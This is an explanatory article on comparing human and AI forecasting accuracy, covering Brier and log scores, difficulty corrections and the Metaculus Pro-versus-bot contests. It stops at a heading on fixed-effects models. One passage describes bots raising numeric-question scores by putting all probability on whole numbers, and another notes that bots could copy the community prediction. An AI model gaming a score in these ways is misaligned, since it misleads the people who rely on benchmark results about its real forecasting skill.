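# Comparing human and AI forecasting results when the questions differ

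## What a forecasting score depends on besides skill

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as an election result, a court ruling or next month's petrol price. The forecaster may be one person, a crowd, a market or a bot, meaning an automated system that runs one or more language models with search and other tools. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule gives each probability a score, and the average over many questions is used to measure accuracy.

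The subject goes back to the geopolitical forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, above all the four-year ACE program run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Competitors gave daily probabilities on hundreds of questions about wars, elections and markets (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). Researchers then used similar questions to test language models, first on past events and later on future ones, as in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

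A good average can mean a good forecaster or easy questions, and nobody can tell which from the average alone.

### The parts of a question

A typical example is Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027* (2025). Its resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which answer counts as correct. An ordinary stock-market flotation counts as Yes, as does a direct listing or a merger with a shell company that already trades, but trading in tokens or derivatives does not. The answer is binary, Yes or No, and the site's crowd at one point put 37% on Yes. The question opened on 31 October 2025 and was scheduled to close on 1 January 2027. Its horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date that determines the outcome, depends on when somebody answers. Someone answering in January 2026 has to forecast about a year ahead, which is quite a different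 task from forecasting only a month ahead at the start of December.

Numeric and multiple-choice questions are also common. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a spring 2026 tournament in which 56% of the questions were binary, 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. For one numeric question, forecasters had to give a full probability distribution for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103. A multiple-choice question offered four bands for where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

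Metaculus, the forecasting platform behind that tournament, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If the criteria cannot settle the outcome, Metaculus annuls the question, which removes it from scoring. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament.

A question's exact resolution criteria can matter more than what the forecaster knows about the world. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Metaculus asked whether the designation would still stand on 1 May. The designation rested on two statutes, one for Defense Department purchasing and one for federal agencies generally, and challenges to them went to separate courts. The question could resolve No only if the designations under both statutes had been struck down or put on hold. In *Anthropic vs USG*, a post of 12 March 2026, a participant in Metaculus' spring tournament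 put 43% on Yes, against 50% for the site's crowd. The same person put 91% on Anthropic still being shut out of government work in practice on that date. The two forecasts differ only because their criteria differ. An earlier version of the post's model had given 14% for Yes, because the participant had assumed that either court could rule on both designations. The question resolved Yes.

The forecasting company FutureSearch later posed a related question about the same dispute, with a deadline in May 2027. A preliminary injunction does not affect how that question resolves, whereas injunctions covering both statutes would have been enough to resolve the Metaculus question as No.

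### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the Anthropic question, the crowd's 50% scored (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25, the blogger's 43% scored 0.325, and the abandoned 14% would have scored 0.740. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some papers use an older form that adds up the squared errors over every answer option, as Merkle and Hartman do because ACE questions had up to five options. That form doubles the score on a Yes/No question, so 50% scores 0.5, and readers comparing figures from different papers have to check which form each uses.

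The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better and zero is perfect. The same three forecasts score −0.69, −0.84 and −1.97. The log score mainly differs from the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses an extra 2.3 if it does not.

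The Brier score and the log score can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose nine of ten events happen. One forecaster gave each event a 99.9% chance, and another gave each a 60% chance. The first has the better mean Brier score, 0.100 against 0.180, but the worse mean log score, −0.69 against −0.55.

Metaculus builds its contest scores from log scores. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural log of the ratio of the probabilities two forecasters gave the actual outcome, so the crowd beat the blogger by 100 × ln(0.50/0.43), or about 15 points. The peer score compares one forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, and its "spot" version uses only their forecasts at a single moment.

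The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they truly believe. Some rules that look sensible lack this property, such as one that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the roll of a fair die. The table gives the expected score for three answers to "will it land on six?", with the Brier score added.

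| Stated chance of a six | Naive rule (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 16.7% (the truth) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Under the naive rule it pays to say 5%, and it would pay even more to say 0%.

ForecastBench's leaderboard now shows a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always saying 50% earns 50%, and perfect foresight earns 100%. They call the index strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader's comment under the post points out a flaw in that argument. On a single question, the index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. Over hundreds of questions this distortion is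 negligible, and forecasters rank the same by the index as by the Brier score.

### The forecaster's error and the event's own uncertainty

Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*. With probability *p* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − *f*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and the score is *f*². The expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p* = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

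Here (*f* − *p*)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the event's uncertainty, which skill cannot reduce. It is highest, at 0.25, for a coin flip and approaches zero as the event becomes certain or impossible.

A perfect forecaster of coin flips, who says 50% each time, gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A sloppy forecaster who says 20% for events that have a 5% chance overstates the risk fourfold but averages 0.15² + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.07, which looks more than three times as good. The sloppy forecaster also gets the better average log score, −0.29 compared with −0.69.

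For a die, *p* is a fact about the die, but for a lawsuit it is better to read *p* as the probability that the best possible use of the available information would give. Nobody ever observes this probability, and as news arrives it drifts towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the unavoidable part of the score.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that uses outcomes instead of the unobservable *p*. As Merkle and Hartman describe it, the mean Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Miscalibration is the mismatch between the stated probabilities and how often such events happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that did not. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by answering every question with the overall share of Yes outcomes, and Merkle and Hartman attribute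 it to the forecasting environment, not the forecaster. In Metaculus' spring tournament, 33% of binary questions resolved Yes, so the uncertainty was 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22.

Two question sets with the same share of Yes outcomes can differ in difficulty. In one set, half the events might have a 10% chance of happening and half a 90% chance. About half will happen, as with coin flips, and Murphy's uncertainty is 0.25 in both cases. But a perfect forecaster scores 0.09 on the mixed set and 0.25 on the coin flips.

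Forecasting scores also depend on how predictable the questions in a domain are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* compares sports betting markets with Metaculus' professional forecasters, who answered mostly geopolitical questions. The markets improved on constant 50% guesses by 0.04 Brier points and the professionals by 0.13, which gives them Brier scores of roughly 0.21 and 0.12. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches close, while many geopolitical questions have a near-certain answer. The difference in scores is therefore no reason to think the professionals would beat the betting markets at sport.

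When two forecasters with the same information answer the same question, both expected scores include *p*(1 − *p*), so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This is the reason for using shared questions. When the questions differ, analysts instead use a difficulty adjustment, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was.

Luck affects scores even when forecasters answer the same questions. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 20% will still beat one who correctly says 5% whenever the event happens, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.90 (lower is better). One or two such surprises in a short contest can easily put the worse forecaster ahead.

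### The people on the other side of the comparison

"Human performance" in this literature means at least five different things.

The general public is the least practised group. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through the survey site Prolific and Facebook advertisements and gave each person an hour to answer 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. The public's forecast on each question is the median of about 49 answers.

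The crowd on a forecasting platform consists of volunteers who pick their own questions and revise their forecasts when they like. Metaculus combines these forecasts into its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This median usually scores better than most of the contributors, because their errors partly cancel.

Traders in a prediction market use real or play money to buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens. The share price serves as the forecast, so nobody has to state a probability.

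Metaculus selects its Pro forecasters for an excellent record on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Ten took part in spring 2026. They had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments. The team's forecast on binary questions was the median of its members' forecasts.

Superforecasters earned the name through top accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe finding such people by starting with thousands of forecasters, posing 100 or more questions, and keeping the top 2%. Good Judgment, the company that owns the trademark, considers only people who have answered at least 100 questions on its open site. Writing for the company in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch insists that Metaculus' Pros are not Superforecasters, since the term covers a trained, team-based process.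 Metaculus replied in July 2026 that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and ranks in the platform's top 0.1%, and that the median Pro has over 900 resolved questions. Both selection procedures look demanding, but they use different questions, so the records do not show which group is better.

The superforecasters in ForecastBench were 39 people who worked for nine days in July 2024. Each first answered 20 random questions alone. About halfway through, they moved to a group stage where they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Questions received eight forecasts on average, but some received only three. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the participants as "working largely alone, with minimal updating". That description understates the group stage but is fair about the updating, because this was a single survey and many of its questions ran for months afterwards.

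### What has to match

Two forecasting scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions at the same time, with the same information, answer format, aggregation method and freedom to skip questions.

The same forecaster can score differently depending on the information it has. Karger and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, twice on questions from markets and forecasting platforms, with prompts that differed only in whether they included the crowd's forecast. Its Brier score was 0.133 without the crowd's forecast and 0.107 with it.

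The score also depends on when the forecast is scored, because *p* can change while a question is open. Somebody who says 50% for the first half of that time and 90% for the second half, on an event that happens, scores 0.25 at the opening, 0.01 at the close and 0.13 as an average over time. All three are legitimate scores for the same forecasts. ACE averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions. Metaculus normally averages over the whole time a question is open too, but it scored the spring contest at the moment each question closed.

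The highest possible score depends on the question format. On Metaculus' baseline score, a log score rescaled so that a forecast that reflects no knowledge earns zero, the maximum is 99.9 on a binary question and 183 on a numeric one. A forecaster who answers a larger share of numeric questions can therefore score higher.

Combining several forecasts tends to improve the score. If three people give probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% for something that happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.068, while their median forecast scores a better 0.040. When a single run of a model is compared with the median of a panel, the panel's score therefore reflects this advantage as well as its skill.

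A forecaster's average score also depends on which questions they skip. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event faces fifty coin flips and fifty events with a 5% chance. Their expected average Brier score is 0.149 if they answer everything and 0.048 if they skip the coin flips. *Scoring Rules*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, lists among the drawbacks of plain averages that other people may have picked easier questions. Metaculus deals with this by ranking tournament entrants on the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any unanswered question. Karger and colleagues require models to answer every question, and they fill in missing answers with the crowd's forecast on market questions and 50% on questions generated from data series.

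Hatch defines a fair contest as one in which both sides have the same questions, start time, information access and scoring rules, with enough questions for the result to matter. Metaculus replied that its contests had met this standard every quarter since 2024. They do meet it on questions and scoring rules, but the working conditions were less equal. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days to forecast, while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts or discussion.

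## Live contests in which people and bots answer the same questions

As part of its AI benchmark, now called FutureEval, Metaculus has held six rounds since mid-2024 in which a team of its Pro forecasters and a team of bots answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The Pros won all six, by as much as 20 points per question in 2025 but by almost nothing in the two rounds of 2026. How much the near-tie means depends on how Metaculus picks and scores the teams and how many questions they share.

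### How a round works

For the spring 2026 round, Metaculus posted 327 questions between 7 January and 15 April. A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed an hour and a half later. Of the 173 bots that took part, 111 came from outside developers competing for $50,000, and Metaculus ran the rest.

Each in-house bot searches the internet, runs a roughly 30-line prompt five times, and submits a combination of the five forecasts. The prompt asks the model to state how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. Outside developers often build more elaborate bots. According to its developer, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several news searches and research tools in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines forecasts from repeated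 runs.

Each week Metaculus also gave ten Pros a random sample of the upcoming bot questions, for a total of 100 over the season. The Pros' tournament was private, so bots could not copy their forecasts. After annulments, 99 shared questions and 198 bot-only questions remained.

Metaculus chose the bot team by adding up each bot's spot peer scores on the bot-only questions and picking the ten bots with the highest totals. A peer score is 100 times the difference between the log of a forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and the average of that log for everyone else. If three bots give 90%, 80% and 60% to something that then happens, their peer scores are 26.2, 8.5 and −34.7, which add up to zero.

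Choosing the team by scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky on those questions, and the same luck would then have raised the team's score against the Pros. Ranking bots by total score instead of average score guards against luck on a small number of questions. A bot called futuresearch answered only 51 questions. Its average would have put it in the top five, but its total put it in 41st place.

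Peer scores from different contests are not comparable, because they depend on the other forecasters in each contest. The community prediction averages 14.8 against ordinary Metaculus users, and GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 against other bots, but these scores do not show that GreeneiBot2 is more accurate than the community.

Once the teams are fixed, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts on binary questions and averages the members' distributions on numeric ones. It then computes the head-to-head score. If the bots' median is 80%, the Pros' median is 90%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.80/0.90) = −11.8, a win for the Pros. If the event does not happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.20/0.10) = +69.3, because they gave the actual outcome 20% and the Pros gave it 10%.

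So on a question like this, the Pros usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot. If such events happen 90% of the time, as the Pros forecast, the bots lose an average of 3.7 points per question. If they happen 80% of the time, the bots gain an average of 4.4 points. The two forecasts score the same on average when the true figure is about 85.5%.

### The six results

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the Pros did better. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true averages consistent with the result, allowing for chance in how events turned out.

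| Round | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated) |

The Pros' lead was largest in Q2 2025, when Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001, so equally good teams would almost never produce such a gap by luck. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a 65% probability where the Pros gave it 80%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 79%.

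In May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) still described the Pros as ahead every season "by a large margin". That description became out of date on 2 September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on 1 December. The interval in the table is derived from the two-sided p-value reported there, 0.935. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence of a near-tie. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4 points to a bot lead of 2.

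There is no fall 2026 result yet. Metaculus (2026) explained in its summer season announcement that the main bot tournament follows the calendar of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the same site. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the result was a near-tie because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins. Similarly, with the 80% and 90% forecasts, the Pros would win 85.5% of the questions at the break-even rate of 85.5% and still score no better on average.

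The improvement from −20.0 to −1.25 is about 19 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 28, which is far too large to be explained by luck alone. But the two rounds used different questions, and head-to-head scoring adjusts for question difficulty only within a round. If most of the spring questions had obvious answers, both teams would have given those answers a probability of about 97%, and the gap would have shrunk even if the bots had not improved.

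The results of Metaculus' own bot provide a rough check on this. In Q2 2025, its bot running OpenAI's o3 came second of 96. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran an o3 bot with nearly the same prompt, and it finished outside the top 20 of 173. Easier questions would not by themselves push one bot so far down a ranking of bots. Some of the fall may be due to the age of o3's training data, but most of it is probably because the other bots got better. There is no Pro comparison for fall 2025 to show when the gap closed.

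Newer models are one likely cause. Metaculus surveyed the developers after the spring tournament, and nine of the ten best-placed outside respondents had used GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, in their final forecasts. Using it correlated with a bot's performance at 0.42, the highest of any feature in the survey, but the correlation was not statistically significant after allowing for the 33 features tested.

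The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, also seems to matter more than it used to. It includes searches, tools and repeated runs. Metaculus' own single-prompt bots took first place in Q1 2025, but the best of them came 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

### How many questions it takes to find a small gap

The spring round's p-value was 0.247 on a one-sided test, or about 0.49 on the two-sided test that Wilson used for the summer round. Neither round showed a significant difference, but that is weak evidence of equal skill if the contest was too small to detect a difference.

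The number of questions needed depends on how much the head-to-head score varies from question to question. The spring 2026 confidence interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points with 99 questions. The same calculation for Q2 2025, which had 93 questions, gives about 42 points. The variation fell because the teams disagreed less in 2026, and a head-to-head score can be large only when they disagree.

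A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. That requires about 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² questions.

| True gap, points per question | Questions needed at spring 2026's variation | Questions needed at Q2 2025's variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 13,700 |
| 2 | 650 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 290 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 100 | 550 |

The spring round was therefore about the right size to detect a 5-point gap but much too small to detect a 1-point gap. If the Pros' true lead was 1.25 points, a round of this size had about a 10% chance of showing a significant difference. At three rounds a year with 100 shared questions each, it would take almost nine years to settle whether there was a 1-point gap, and the bots would be entirely different by then. The summer result suggests it would take even longer, because that round's standard deviation was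 a little over 30 if it also had about 100 shared questions.

A gap that small hardly matters in practice, though. One point is the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 80% and 79.2%. With a five-point gap, the lower probability would be 76%, which somebody making many decisions from the forecasts might notice. The spring round's results do not rule out a Pro lead of almost five points.

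These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. But a contest might include four questions on whether a company's share price will end the month above $90, $100, $110 and $120. A single piece of bad news could settle all four, and a forecaster who happened to be pessimistic would be right four times because of one guess. If the scores on *m* related questions have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry as much information as scores on *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) unrelated questions. Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.6 unrelated ones.

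To deal with this, Metaculus gives some of the bot-only questions weights in the bots' totals. The weights made little difference in spring. Without them, the top ten bots in the bot tournament would have been the same, with eighth and tenth place swapped. The 99 shared questions all had a weight of 1, so if several of them depended on the same event, the published interval understates the uncertainty.

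### What still differs when the questions are the same

Bots can do a lot of research in their 90 minutes, so the Pros' three days may be less of an advantage than they seem. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these contests.

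Forecasting late may even have helped the bots. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when a question closed, and every bot forecast used news from the final 90 minutes. The Pros could also revise until then, but questions closed at all hours, and a Pro who made a forecast on the first day and didn't update it relied on older news. Two days of news can matter a lot on a question about a court ruling expected that week.

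Being able to talk helped the Pros, because one who spotted a catch in the resolution criteria could warn the other nine. The bots could not warn one another, and developers in Metaculus' survey described misread criteria as one cause of very bad misses. But people who see one another's forecasts also tend to converge, so their errors cancel less in the median.

Two of the rules favored the bots. Developers could change their bots during the season, for instance by switching to a newer model, so the team's score reflects whichever versions its ten developers were running at the time. Metaculus also chose the bot team based on results from the same season, whereas the Pros had qualified on earlier records. Excluding the shared questions from the selection removes most of the bots' advantage from luck, but not all of it. A bot that guessed right about a major event could gain on a bot-only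 question that counted toward selection, and again on a related question against the Pros.

Bots can also exploit the format of numeric questions, because they submit their distributions as data while people draw theirs on a screen. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers. This raises the bot's score without making it any better at predicting the answer. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

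The Pros are allowed to use AI, and Metaculus notes that they do use language models. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The contests therefore compare bots with skilled people who have AI tools, so a bot team that matches the Pros may already forecast better than they could without AI.

All the spring questions resolved between January and May 2026. The result says nothing about forecasts a year or more ahead.

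### Why single Pros outranked single bots

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the 99 shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. GreeneiBot2 was tenth, Preseen-Atlas eleventh and the last Pro twelfth. Wilson found that in summer only four Pros ranked above every bot, and six were in the top ten.

Nearly every Pro beat every bot even though the two teams were close, which can happen when the bots make their errors on different questions. Suppose three Pros and three bots forecast three events, all of which happen. The Pros always say 85%. On each question, two bots also say 85% and one says 50%, with a different bot saying 50% each time. Both medians are 85% on every question, so the team score is zero. But each bot loses 100 × ln(0.85/0.50), or about 53 points, on the question where it said 50%, which puts it an average of 17.7 points per question behind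 every Pro.

The spring scores fit this explanation. Against the Pro team, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had less to gain from a median, because each had already seen what the other nine thought. This ranking therefore compares individual Pros who had expert colleagues with individual bots that had none.

The ranking also makes the Pros' advantage look more certain than it was. The ninth Pro averaged 20.57 points per question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49. The bot missed five questions, and would have passed the ninth Pro on total score if it had kept up its average on those. Preseen-Chestnut, another of Preseen's bots, averaged 23.16, higher than all but four Pros, but it answered only 71 questions and came 15th on total score. The interval around its average ran from 11 to 35, so the high average could easily be luck.

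The team score matters to somebody choosing between a panel of ten Pros and a combination of ten good bots, and in 2026 it shows no clear difference. The individual ranking matters to somebody who can run only one bot, and who in spring would probably have done better with a Pro, provided the Pro could still consult the other Pros.

### The open Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament with new questions each week. Anyone can enter, and bots compete directly against the site's users. Metaculus reports these placings for its own single-prompt bots, which ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in spring 2026.

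| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among entrants who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The spring bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who answered most of the questions. The second figure is a much better guide to accuracy, because the Cup ranks entrants by total score. A forecaster who averages 10 points on 50 questions, for a total of 500, ranks above one who averages 25 points on 12 questions, for a total of 300. Most entrants answer few questions, whereas a bot can easily answer nearly all of them. In all three Cups the bot's place is the same in both columns, so everyone who finished above it had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

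Bots from specialist developers have done better. De Neufville reports that Preseen took third place in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621.

Based on results like these, Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" in the Cup. This is a fair description of the leaderboard in August, but the placings are not strong enough evidence to support it as a claim about skill. A lead of 40 points is smaller than the 69 points that a single surprise was worth in the example with forecasts of 80% and 90%. Several bots enter each Cup, which gives them several chances of a lucky season, and laertes was not among the top 20 individuals on the shared questions in spring. Although De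 Neufville works with one of the companies involved, he compares the Cup placings to exhibition results and does not treat them as proof that bots equal the best people.

Copying is also easier in a public tournament than in the private one for Pros. On its main site, Metaculus eventually reveals the community prediction, which has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A bot that moved its forecasts towards the community prediction would do well even with little information about the events.

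### The FutureEval model leaderboard

A third part of FutureEval tests language models without help from outside developers. Metaculus gives each major model the same prompt and current news, runs it on most open questions on its site, and combines five forecasts per question. It turns the results into a skill score, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set at zero. The leaderboard also shows the Pros and the community prediction, and Metaculus updates it as questions resolve rather than at the end of a season.

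In the latest standings that Metaculus has described in detail, from May 2026, the best single model scored close to the community prediction and about 16 peer points behind the Pros. That gap is roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Metaculus drew a straight line through the scores of successive models and projected that single-prompt models would overtake the Pros around June 2027.

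The 16-point gap on the leaderboard is much larger than the bot team's −1.25 in spring, even though peer scores and head-to-head scores use nearly the same scale. Most of the difference comes from which AI forecasters are tested. The leaderboard tests one model with a basic prompt, while the contest tests the median of ten carefully built bots. In fall 2025, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a single-prompt bot by 5 to 11 points per question, and in spring 2026 combining bots added another 2 or 3. Subtracting both from 16 leaves 2 to 9 points, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different seasons.

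Metaculus estimates that single-prompt models gain about 0.9 points a month, so the same figures suggest that good scaffolding keeps specialist bots around nine months ahead. Alexander put the lag at about six months in November 2026 and expected general-purpose models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year, much earlier than Metaculus projected.

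## Theory and simulation: correcting scores for question difficulty

Metaculus runs a panel of Pros alongside its bots, but other human benchmarks can be much older than the models people compare with them. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024. Models released since then have answered different questions, so comparing their scores with the superforecasters' requires adjusting for question difficulty.

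Adjusting for difficulty matters because scores vary far more between questions than between forecasters. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy ran 12 versions of an AI forecasting agent on 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for 2.7%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and attributed 85.2% of the variation to questions and 0.5% to models, although seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely.

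Kevin Murphy scored each forecast by the percentage probability it gave to the actual outcome. His results imply a standard deviation of about 19 points between questions and 4 points between versions of the agent. If two equally good forecasters each answered 100 random questions, with no overlap, the difference between their average scores would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points from the choice of questions alone. That is most of the typical difference between two versions of the agent.

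Part of the variation in scores between questions is luck. When an event with a 5% chance happens, nearly everyone gets a very bad score, and the question looks hard even though 5% was a sensible forecast. Most corrections for difficulty also remove this luck.

### Scores relative to peers

The simplest correction subtracts the average score of everyone who answered the same question. Many tournament studies also divide by the spread. If forecaster *i* has a Brier score of Bᵢⱼ on question *j*, and all the scores on that question have mean Mⱼ and standard deviation Sⱼ, the standardized score is

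zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − Mⱼ) ÷ Sⱼ.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used this score to rank about 2,000 people who could choose their own questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardized scores separately for each day a question was open, so nobody gained by waiting until the news had made the answer obvious. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person, and that median also changes as news arrives.

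Dividing by the spread can make a trivial lead on an easy question, where everyone scores about the same, count as much as a large lead on a contested question. It also distorts incentives, because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose half of a large field says 5% and half says 15%. Their Brier scores differ by 0.18 if the event happens and by only 0.02 if it does not, so the same Brier penalty counts nine times as much when the event does not happen. Somebody who believes the chance is 10% then gets the best expected score by saying about 1%.

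*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) applies the plain subtraction to AI systems and reports results separately for easy, medium and hard questions. It measures difficulty by how uncertain the systems' average forecast was, so the outcome doesn't affect a question's difficulty rating. To put questions with different numbers of options on one scale, it divides score differences by the score for spreading probability evenly over the options. On the older form of the Brier score, that is 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five.

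All these methods assume that every question attracted an equally strong field of forecasters. A forecaster who beats a weak field by 0.04 may be worse than one who beats a strong field by 0.02.

### Skill scores and the market's own score

A skill score compares a forecaster with a fixed reference forecast instead of a changing field:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean Brier score ÷ reference's mean Brier score).

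A forecaster who matches the reference gets a skill score of 0, and one with perfect foresight gets 1. The skill score corrects for difficulty only if the reference does worse on harder questions. A constant 50% forecast always has a Brier score of 0.25, so using it as the reference only rescales the Brier score. Metaculus's baseline score does not adjust for difficulty either, because its reference is an even split between the options.

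The ratio is unreliable on small samples. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the reference forecast is 5% for each while a forecaster gives 10%. Over many such questions, the forecaster's skill score would be −0.05, slightly worse than the reference. But there is a 60% chance that none of the ten events happens, in which case the forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, the reference's is 0.0025, and the skill score is −3. If one event happens, the forecaster scores slightly better than the reference.

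Subtracting avoids this problem. On questions that come from a prediction market, analysts can subtract the Brier score that the market price earned on the same question. If the price was *m*, the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, the adjusted score is

(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)² + *c*,

where *c* is the market's average Brier score over all questions. Adding *c* back makes the result look like an ordinary Brier score. Leaving *c* aside, the expected value for an event with probability *p* is

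(*f* − *p*)² − (*m* − *p*)².

The adjustment cancels the event's own uncertainty and removes much of the luck. If the true chance and the price are both 10% and a forecaster says 20%, the raw Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The adjusted score is −0.17 or +0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.06. An analyst using the adjusted score therefore needs only a ninth as many questions to measure this forecaster with the same precision.

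The market's error, (*m* − *p*)², remains, so a forecaster can beat the market by a wide margin on a badly priced question without being especially good.

When everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score cannot change the ranking, because the amount subtracted is the same for everyone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a company that builds forecasting systems, proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In that case, an "edge over the market" column only repeats the Brier ranking, though it can look like a separate test of skill.

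In a simulated world, researchers can estimate the true probability *p* of an event without relying on the market, then score only the error in the forecast *f*, (*f* − *p*)². *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) includes such questions about games of Freeciv, a strategy game. On 750 questions with mid-range probabilities, 24 models averaged 0.141, much worse than the 0.075 from always forecasting 50%.

Even this score depends on how researchers select the questions. Suppose an event happens in 20% of all games, and a forecaster who knows nothing else says 20%. If the researchers pick games so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this forecaster's expected error is 0.173, compared with 0.083 for someone who always says 50%. *ForecastBench-Sim* gives a version of this calculation and checks its results with weights that undo the selection. With these weights, the models' average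 barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.143, and their ranking was nearly the same.

### The two-way fixed effects model

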